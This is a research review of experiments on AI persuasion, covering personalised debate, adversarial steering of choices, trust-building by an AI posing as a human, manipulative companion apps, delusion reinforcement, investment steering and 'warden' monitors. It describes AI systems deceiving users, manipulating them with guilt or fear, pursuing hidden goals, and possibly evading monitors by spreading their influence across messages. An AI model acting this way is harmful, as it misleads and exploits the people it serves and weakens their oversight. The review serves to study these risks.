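If the warehouse manager had used the same AI system every day for a year, it could draw on a record of her worries and past decisions, and she would be used to relying on it. A chatbot in a paid experiment usually has only one conversation with each participant and little information about them, so these experiments may understate how much an assistant or companion could influence a regular user.

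### What six personal details were worth

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether having personal information about someone makes it easier to persuade them. In ten-minute online debates, 900 Americans argued about topics such as school uniforms with either GPT-4 or another participant. Software assigned the sides at random, and people rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

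The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal details. It shows the change in the odds that someone ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal details | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

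An 81% rise in the odds means that when GPT-4 with personal details and a human opponent differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was ahead 64% of the time, compared with 50% if they had been equally good. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. Its advantage on the rating scale was about a third of a point. Part of that advantage came from avoiding a backlash, since people facing the other three kinds of opponent tended to become more committed to the side they had been arguing for.

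The table doesn't show that the personal details caused the advantage, because GPT-4 may be a better debater than most people even without them. Testing their effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to tell whether the details made GPT-4 much more persuasive or no more persuasive.

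The much larger Science study of British adults found that personal information added 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Both results could be right, because GPT-4's instructions in the debates limited it to one or two sentences per stage. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a policy and each listener would respond to only one. A persuader with room for three has a 30% chance of including the right one, and could do far better by knowing the listener, but that knowledge adds nothing if there is room for all ten. Personal knowledge may therefore matter most in short messages, such as advertisements and texts, and least in the long, fact-filled conversations where AI has been most persuasive.

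Age and party are also a poor guide to what would change someone's mind, since most political messages move different groups by similar amounts. The believers in conspiracy theories gave the AI more useful information by explaining their reasons for believing. An AI that talks with people doesn't need to buy this information, because they will often supply it themselves.

### A program trained on people's choices

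Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a different kind of personal knowledge, a running prediction of what each person would do next. In their simplest game, a player repeatedly picked one of two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The researchers wanted a program that would get players to prefer one particular square, the target. It had to make each square pay out exactly 25 times over the whole game, so it could not just put all the rewards on the target. They built it in four steps:

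1. They took the choices that 484 people had made in an earlier version of the game.
2. They trained a small neural network on these choices to predict which square a player would pick next. This network served as a simulated player.
3. They trained a second program against the simulated player for hundreds of thousands of steps. Before each round it decided which squares would pay, and the training rewarded it whenever the simulated player picked the target.
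4. The trained program then played against 157 new people, using the simulated player to keep track of each person's likely next move.

The new players picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two equally generous squares. If the program could have pushed them towards the other square equally well, its steering range was about 40 points. It mainly worked by putting rewards on the unwanted square when the player was unlikely to pick it, so the player rarely saw them. This resembles the earlier example of an AI that shows a listener only the 30 favourable items out of 100, except that here players missed the other evidence through their own choices.

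Training on human data made a large difference. The simulated human player made the target choice 76% of the time with the program trained on that data, compared with 58% with a program trained against a standard learning formula.

But the game favoured the program in ways few important decisions would. Players made about 100 nearly identical choices, so the program could make a mistake, see the result and adjust within seconds. It could also learn from hundreds of people who had already faced the same choice. A manager, by contrast, decides once whether to close a particular warehouse, and the consequences may take years to appear. The players also had no reason to resist, because neither square was better than the other.

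The program also controlled the players' rewards and never told them anything, so its influence was not persuasion as this report defines it. It more closely resembles an app that decides when to send a notification or what to show next. Each user makes thousands of small choices in such an app, and a steering range of 40 points over those choices could be valuable without giving the app much control over larger decisions.

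In another of the researchers' games, an investor could send money to a partner, played by the program. The amount tripled on the way, and the program chose how much to return. When its aim was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last of the ten rounds. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which fraudsters also commonly use.

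### Worked example: do small effects add up?

Suppose each contact with an AI moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift disappears before the next contact. The shift stops growing when the loss between contacts equals the gain from one. If 80% disappears each time, the shift levels off at 12.5 points, because 80% of 12.5 is 10. If only 20% disappears, it levels off at 50 points, because 20% of 50 is 10.

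| Contacts so far | Shift if 80% is lost between contacts | Shift if 20% is lost | Shift if 20% is lost and each contact covers a fifth of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 44.6 | 27.5 |
| Eventually | 12.5 | 50 | 27.8 |

These are the shifts immediately after a contact. Just before the next contact, the long-run shifts in the first two cases would be 2.5 and 40 points.

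Someone who starts in the middle of the scale can move at most 50 points in either direction. In the 20% case, an AI could eventually push her to whichever end it chose, a steering range of 100 points. So a persuader with a modest effect could in principle make her opinion a foregone conclusion if it contacted her repeatedly and she forgot slowly.

The last column assumes, more realistically, that people become harder to move as they approach the end of the scale. If she starts 50 points from the end and each contact covers a fifth of the remaining distance, the shift levels off at about 28 points and the range at about 56.

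### How much is left by the next contact

The best data on forgetting come from follow-ups after one or two conversations. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and faded at that rate, the total effect would level off at about 16 or 17 points. If forgetting happened at a constant rate, roughly 80% of the effect would remain after a week, and weekly conversations would move the total towards 50 points.

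Forgetting is probably faster than that at first and slower later. At a constant rate, only about 1% of an effect would be left after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 15% after five to ten months in the debater experiments. Much of the loss may therefore come in the first few days, and weekly contact would then add up to less than 50 points. The small part that lasts could matter more over many contacts, because it would build up even if the contacts were months apart.

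Some changes fade much less. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs showed no detectable rebound after two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 50 people. When a chatbot argued for more lenient moral standards, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 at the follow-up. But everyone in the lenient group had started above 5, while the control group averaged 5.6, and unusually high ratings tend to fall on a second measurement anyway.

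The bigger uncertainty is whether a tenth conversation persuades people as much as the first. By then the AI has used its best arguments, and the person may have noticed that it always takes the same side. Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz shrank with each question, which suggests that people learn about a persuader over time. But the quiz lasted only one session. Its answers could also sometimes show that Claude was wrong, which rarely happens in an argument about tax policy.

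In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how much their opinion had changed. These data could help show what repeated contact adds, but the study had no comparison group that had unrelated conversations, and people are not good judges of how far their opinions have moved. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, which shows how hard it is to keep people's attention.

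### A week of friendly messages

Fraudsters who pose as romantic partners or friends rely on repeated contact. They may spend weeks or months building trust before they suggest an investment. They often let the victim withdraw some early "profits", much as the program in the investment game repaid generously at first. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) compared an AI with human operators at the trust-building stage.

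Researchers told 22 people, mostly from a university, that they would be texting two strangers for a week. One was a human with six hours of training in fraudsters' methods. The other was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a detailed life story and instructions to deny being an AI. It split its messages into short bursts, added typos and delays, and wrote first after a long silence. Every day it received summaries of the earlier conversations, so it could ask about things the participant had mentioned.

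Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and rated it more trustworthy than the human. Several described it as a good listener. Some briefly suspected it, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses, even when it forgot a participant's name. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent about ten and four people, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. Real fraudsters also have far more practice than the human partners did. The trial is still good evidence that current models can keep up a false identity for a week and win people's trust.

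This result is weaker evidence of control. More than half the participants turned down a harmless request that would have cost them nothing, from someone they liked and had talked to every day for a week. More of them would presumably have refused to invest their savings, although a real fraudster would have had more time and would have dropped unpromising targets early.

### A month with a chatbot

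Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied attachment in a much larger trial. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

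In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. They still grew more attached, reporting more sadness each week about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. Most of this increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

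The measure most relevant to persuasion is reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points, and the subject of conversation mattered more. In the first week, people who talked about emotional matters scored about 7 points higher than those who discussed politics, and in the fourth week the gap was 10 points. People who talked about emotional matters also became more willing to share personal information.

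A month of short conversations can make people rely slightly more on an AI, but the trial didn't test whether attached users were easier to persuade. In the experiments where an AI argued for and against conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent users were harder, so the net effect of long use on persuasion is unclear. Giving the model access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found it, but these ratings don't measure persuasion.

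Other studies have found mixed evidence on dependence. Fang (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused heavy use instead of resulting from it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

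It also cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These messages kept people talking longer. Companies therefore already have a commercial reason to keep users in contact, and small effects can accumulate only if contact continues.

### When users hand over the decision

Experiments can't show what happens when people use an assistant freely for months. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed ordinary use instead, drawing on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to rate each conversation for signs that it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments or take over decisions that depended on the user's values.

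Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

In one pattern, people had the AI write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and sent them with few or no changes. The AI's steering range over what such a user sends is probably close to 100 points, because she would send a warm message or a cold one depending on which it drafted. It doesn't need to persuade her, because she has already decided to follow it. Some users later regretted messages that they felt were not really theirs.

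This is the most plausible route to a foregone conclusion in these data, and it depends more on trust than on argument. It is also rare. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600. Sharma and colleagues think this is an underestimate, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

Users seem to like such conversations, giving those with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains its models on these ratings could unintentionally make them more likely to validate users and make decisions for them. Among rated conversations, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

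### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

Some users have developed or deepened delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, and a few of these cases have ended in harm. People often cite them as proof that AI can make anyone believe anything. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the AI told people, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, that they were right about being stalked by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, using words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god.

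Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Evidence that a user had taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, about one in 2,100. At 100 million conversations a day, the higher rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. But these figures don't measure how common delusions are:

- The severe category also includes conversations in which the AI made up information, and the researchers could not diagnose anyone.
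- They counted conversations, so one person who returned 50 times would count 50 times.
- When cases are this rare, small errors matter. If the rating model had wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases.

People who are already struggling seem to be most at risk. Distortion was more common when users showed signs of crisis or isolation, were strongly attached to the AI, depended on it or treated it as an authority. The false belief usually started with the user, who brought a suspicion to the AI, asked for confirmation, got it and returned with a bigger suspicion. Someone who already feels watched may turn to a chatbot because of that feeling, so some of these people might have become delusional without the chatbot.

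These cases are therefore poor evidence that an AI can steer anyone at will. In most of them the AI followed the direction the user was already heading. How far it can steer people depends on whether it could also have led the same person the other way. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare vulnerability will produce many terrible stories. If only one person in 10,000 were susceptible, a service with 800 million users would still have 80,000 susceptible users.

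But the low rates are not evidence that most people can resist. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and in nearly all of the rest the AI wasn't trying to change the user's mind. The models that reinforced delusions did so without a plan, by agreeing too readily. A system that deliberately exploited loneliness or suspicion, remembered what had worked and kept using it might affect many more people. The rate at which an agreeable assistant reinforces delusions by accident gives little idea of how many.

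## From changed opinions to costly and shared decisions

A manager who rates a plan to close a warehouse at 70 out of 100 still has to sign the order, tell forty people that they are losing their jobs, and defend the decision if sales recover. Unlike the rating, the decision could cost her money or damage her reputation, and colleagues may have to agree to it. She may also have weeks to reconsider. Delay usually works against a persuader, since opinions that an AI has shifted tend to drift back, but it also gives the AI time for another conversation.

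Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, object in *AI as Normal Technology* that people in persuasion experiments mostly risk nothing, or do something they might have done anyway, such as giving a bonus to charity. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with AI tools, at persuading others to act against their own interest. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, disputes this prediction. AI has since beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but none of those experiments asked people to act against their own interest, so they don't settle the dispute.

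### Getting people to sign a petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to do something slightly more demanding. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults chatted for about seven minutes with a leading AI model. The model tried to persuade most of them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, and discussed a neutral topic with the rest. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they finished every step.

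The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Its effect on giving was smaller. In the first experiment, people gave about 8 pence more from a bonus that ranged from 50 pence to £4.

The researchers then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at raising support for a petition, as in earlier work, but in the second experiment they won the fewest extra signatures, 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and an AI that could mix all the strategies added 23.7.

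The correlations are limited evidence because they rest on only 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and eight in the second. The true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first and higher still in the second. The correlations also compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so people whose opinions moved may still have been more likely to sign. The result for information is firmer, because the researchers committed to testing it before they ran the second experiment and both experiments gave the same result. So the number of factual claims an AI makes, which predicts fairly well how far it moves opinions, may be a poor guide to what it can get people to do.

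The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among those who did. Many of the extra signatures therefore came from sympathisers who needed prompting. A campaign would highly value being able to get sympathisers to sign, but this involves much less control over people's choices than getting opponents to sign.

### Manipulation that changed little

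*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the Google DeepMind experiments that King described, which also measured actions. The 10,101 participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim of winning them over to one side. In half of these chats, the model had instructions to manipulate, for example by provoking fear or guilt. In the other half, it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.

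The table compares the AI with cards that were also one-sided, so "no clear difference" means the AI did not clearly do better than a slanted leaflet.

| Subject | Beliefs | A step that cost nothing | A step that cost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI changed more | AI led more people to agree to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Investment | AI changed more | No clear difference in asking to see a financial adviser | AI led more people to stake a bonus on their chosen portfolio |
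| Health | Mixed | No clear difference in asking to see a health adviser | No clear difference in paying for a trial of the supplement |

Participants backed their changed beliefs with money only in the investment task, where they were risking a bonus of about £1. The poor result in the health task may be weak evidence of how carefully people protect their bodies, because participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that subject. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be due to its safety training. The cards for the health task were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users.

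Attempted manipulation was a poor predictor of success. Using another AI to check the policy conversations, the team found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions were about equally successful on policy. Manipulative instructions did help in some other cases, such as reversing people's choice of supplement. People's beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt and more in those that maligned another group, but no tactic predicted what people did. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

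Results for Indian participants also differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their existing views but more likely to act. Most research on AI persuasion uses British and American volunteers, so its estimates may not hold for much of the world.

### Choosing the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether AI could lead people to a choice that was certain to leave them worse off. Each of 2,300 investors decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six rounds, then chose between two companies offering the same fund. The first charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, someone who invested 100 units a round would keep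 89.2 of them with the first company and 91.2 with the second, while someone who invested 50 would keep 43.7 with the first and 42.7 with the second. For any amount, one company was better however the market moved, but few people would see which one without doing the calculation.

Of the investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better company. The others received advice from a chatbot or a person promoting one of the two companies, picked at random. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the company they promoted.

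| Adviser | Chose the better company when the adviser promoted it | Chose it when the adviser promoted the worse one | Steering range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Paid amateurs | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

The chatbot's range is much wider than Claude's 34-point range in the trivia quiz, though most people sent it only one or two messages. The group with professional advisers was small, so the advisers' exact place in the ranking is uncertain. Investors who would have done well on their own were also easy to mislead. Among those who invested enough for the second company to be the better choice, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot argued against it.

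Greubel and colleagues expected people to be warier of a bank's chatbot. These investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice, yet the chatbot steered them just as well. They didn't know which company earned the bank its bonus, so they couldn't protect themselves by doing the opposite of what the chatbot recommended, but they could have ignored it and done the calculation themselves. Mercier's advice to check whether a speaker's interests match your own is hard to follow when you know only that some conflict exists.

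This experiment partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because it shows people losing real money by following an AI, though they lost very little. At the fund's average growth, choosing the worse company cost an investor at most about 9 pence, and almost nothing if she invested about 67 units a round, the amount at which the two companies were equally good. She had little reason to spend ten minutes calculating which was better. Someone choosing where to keep a £50,000 pension would have more reason to check, since a 2% difference would cost her £1,000.

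The investors also misjudged which company served their interest, so they didn't knowingly act against it. An AI trying to harm someone could likewise convince her that a loss is a gain. That is probably much easier than persuading her to accept a loss she can see, and fraudsters almost always take the easier approach.

Researchers can't ethically raise the stakes much further. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so experiments may never provide direct evidence about ruinous decisions. People with something to protect may resist more firmly. In a 2026 UK test, for example, the maintainer of an open-source software project did not give in to an AI agent's pressure.

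### When several people have to agree

Many costly decisions need more than one person's consent. Suppose that closing a warehouse takes three signatures and that an AI has a 60% chance of persuading each approver. If the three decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). With ten approvers, it falls to about 0.6%.

But the approvers may all rely on the same AI's briefing. If they consult nothing else, a briefing that convinces one will usually convince the others, and the chance that all three agree approaches 60%. The second and third signatures add almost no protection in that case. If they relied entirely on the briefing for half of all proposals and judged the other half independently, all three would agree about 41% of the time.

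A well-written briefing may make this worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 320 people saw an AI's prediction about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some also saw the AI's written explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. More persuasive explanations didn't improve accuracy either. The AI in this experiment had no aim of its own, and people found out after each decision whether they had been right. Approvers who read a slanted briefing would usually get no such feedback.

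The voting rule matters as much as the number of people. In the next table, members decide independently, and each approves a proposal 60% of the time when the AI argues for it and 40% when the AI argues against it, a steering range of 20 points.

| Who decides | Approval when the AI argues for | Approval when it argues against | Steering range over the outcome (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | 40% | 20 |
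| Three people, all of whom must agree | 22% | 6% | 15 |
| Three people, by majority | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Eleven people, by majority | 75% | 25% | 51 |
| 101 people, by majority | 98% | 2% | 96 |

Requiring everyone to agree makes it hard for an AI to get a proposal approved but easy for it to get one blocked. When the AI argues against the proposal, the three approvers block it 94% of the time. Under majority voting in a large group, the chance influences on individual members cancel out, and a small push in one direction decides nearly every group vote. The outcome for the group of 101 is close to a foregone conclusion, although no single member's vote is.

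This works only if the group is nearly evenly split and its members decide separately. If members approved 30% of the time when the AI argued for the proposal and 10% when it argued against, a group of 101 would reject it almost every time in both cases, and the AI's range over the outcome would be close to zero. If all 101 followed one briefing that convinced either everyone or nobody, they would behave like a single person and the range would fall back to 20 points. Sharing an AI therefore helps a persuader who needs unanimous approval, but makes the result less certain for one who needs only a majority.

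Real committees also discuss their decisions. One member who objects can make it easier for others to object, as the single dissenter did in Asch's experiments, and members with different information may notice what a briefing left out. But a third approver who sees two signatures may assume that somebody has already checked. Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion put one person in front of one AI, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that theirs only partly address the manipulation of groups. Estimates of how well discussion protects a committee from a slanted briefing are therefore mostly guesswork.

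### Close elections

Suppose that, without any AI, a candidate would lose an election by 490,000 votes to 510,000. An AI then persuades 20,000 of her opponent's voters to switch, and she wins by 510,000 to 490,000. Her share has risen by two points, and the other 980,000 people, 98% of voters, have voted as they would have anyway. If the AI had worked for her opponent, she would have lost.

The AI's aim determined who won, so its steering range was 100 points over the result but only a few points over a typical voter. Worries about elections therefore don't depend on near-certain persuasion of individual voters, and evidence that most voters are hard to move doesn't remove them.

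Such a result is harder to achieve than the arithmetic suggests. A two-point shift changes the winner only when the candidates are less than four points apart, and a campaign can't be sure in advance which contests will be that close. The opponent may have an equally good AI. The campaign must also reach enough people. The chatbot advertisements that Chen and colleagues tested would have gained votes from about 0.04% of the adults they targeted, enough to change the result only if the margin was below about a tenth of a point.

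### Second opinions and warnings

An approver who relied on the shared briefing could get a second opinion from another person or a different AI. When an AI had changed people's belief in conspiracy theories, a second AI with access to everything the first had said undid the effect within minutes. In real life, people have to realise that they need a second opinion, and someone an AI has just persuaded often won't.

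In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI that reads a conversation as it happens and, unprompted, sends the user private warnings when it suspects manipulation. It can't block or edit the other AI's messages. Each of 120 people did four tasks with an AI assistant: hiring one of two candidates, deciding which files a coding assistant could read, choosing a business strategy, and picking an investment fund. In two of the four tasks, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate.

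The assistant reached its hidden goal 65.4% of the time when users had no warden and 30.4% when they had one. The warden helped least in hiring, where the 19-point fall could be due to chance. In the other three tasks, the assistant's success fell by 38 to 45 points. The 65.4% is not a steering range, because some people would have made the same choice anyway, and the study had no group deciding without an assistant to show how many. The reduction is still large, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant. In simulations with AI models as the users, even wardens much less capable than the manipulator reduced its success by about 21 points on average.

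Warnings also made some decisions worse. When the assistant had no hidden goal, users with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision. In hiring, for instance, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. If most assistants are honest, these errors could outnumber the manipulations prevented. Suppose one conversation in 20 involves manipulation. Over 1,000 conversations, the warden would prevent about 18 successful manipulations (35% of 50) and spoil about 82 good decisions (8.6% of 950). The warden would still be worth using for payments and passwords, where one mistake does far more harm than a little extra caution, but probably not for choosing a restaurant.

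The researchers used ordinary models for both roles. They didn't test an assistant trained to get past a warden, for instance by spreading its influence over many messages so that no single one looks suspicious. An assistant that used only selected true facts might also be harder to catch, since the warden would have its messages but not the facts it left out.

Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average. That trust helps when the warden is honest, but it also means a dishonest one could do a lot of damage. The 8.6-point fall shows that the warden's messages changed decisions even when there was nothing to warn about. Users would need to know who built the warden, and a company that supplied both the assistant and the warden could hardly check itself independently.

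### Who supplies the arguments

Second opinions are useful only if they come from different sources. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna (2025) worries that a few powerful companies could dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of reasons that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. His worry doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion. When he wrote, research suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and he doubted that it would ever be much more persuasive than they are, partly because people are vigilant.

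He starts from the fact that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all alone. People therefore rely on others, including newspapers, universities and friends, to supply a fair sample. AI can produce arguments for any position, as the sophists of ancient Greece were said to do for a fee, and it can do so quickly enough that they could crowd out the ones people write. Only a few companies can afford to build the best models, so they could decide which arguments most people encounter. This would be a problem even if they meant well, because they could be wrong.

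McKenna also doubts that rules can solve the problem. A rule that allowed AI to persuade people only of true things would require somebody to decide what is true. If a health agency used a chatbot to promote a new vaccine, people who distrusted the vaccine would see the chatbot as propaganda and would dispute the rule too.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* quotes a similar conclusion that Hackenburg and colleagues draw from their experiments with debaters. Even if two rival campaigns had equal access to the best models and the contest looked fair, the company that built the models could tilt it by deciding which positions they will argue for. The researchers also think cheaper persuasion could help groups with few resources.

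Open models are the main reason to doubt that a few companies will have this much control. Anyone can download and adapt them, and even small ones can be persuasive, so producing arguments may be easier than McKenna suggests. But it may still be as hard to reach people as McKenna suggests, because a person who uses one assistant for everything gets her arguments from that assistant, however many other models exist.

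Whoever controls the supply of arguments also controls which options people hear about, and a steering range doesn't measure that second kind of control. If the manager's assistant never mentions that she could rent out half the warehouse, she may never consider it. She could learn of that option from a colleague who once ran a warehouse, or from another assistant, unless it left out the same option.
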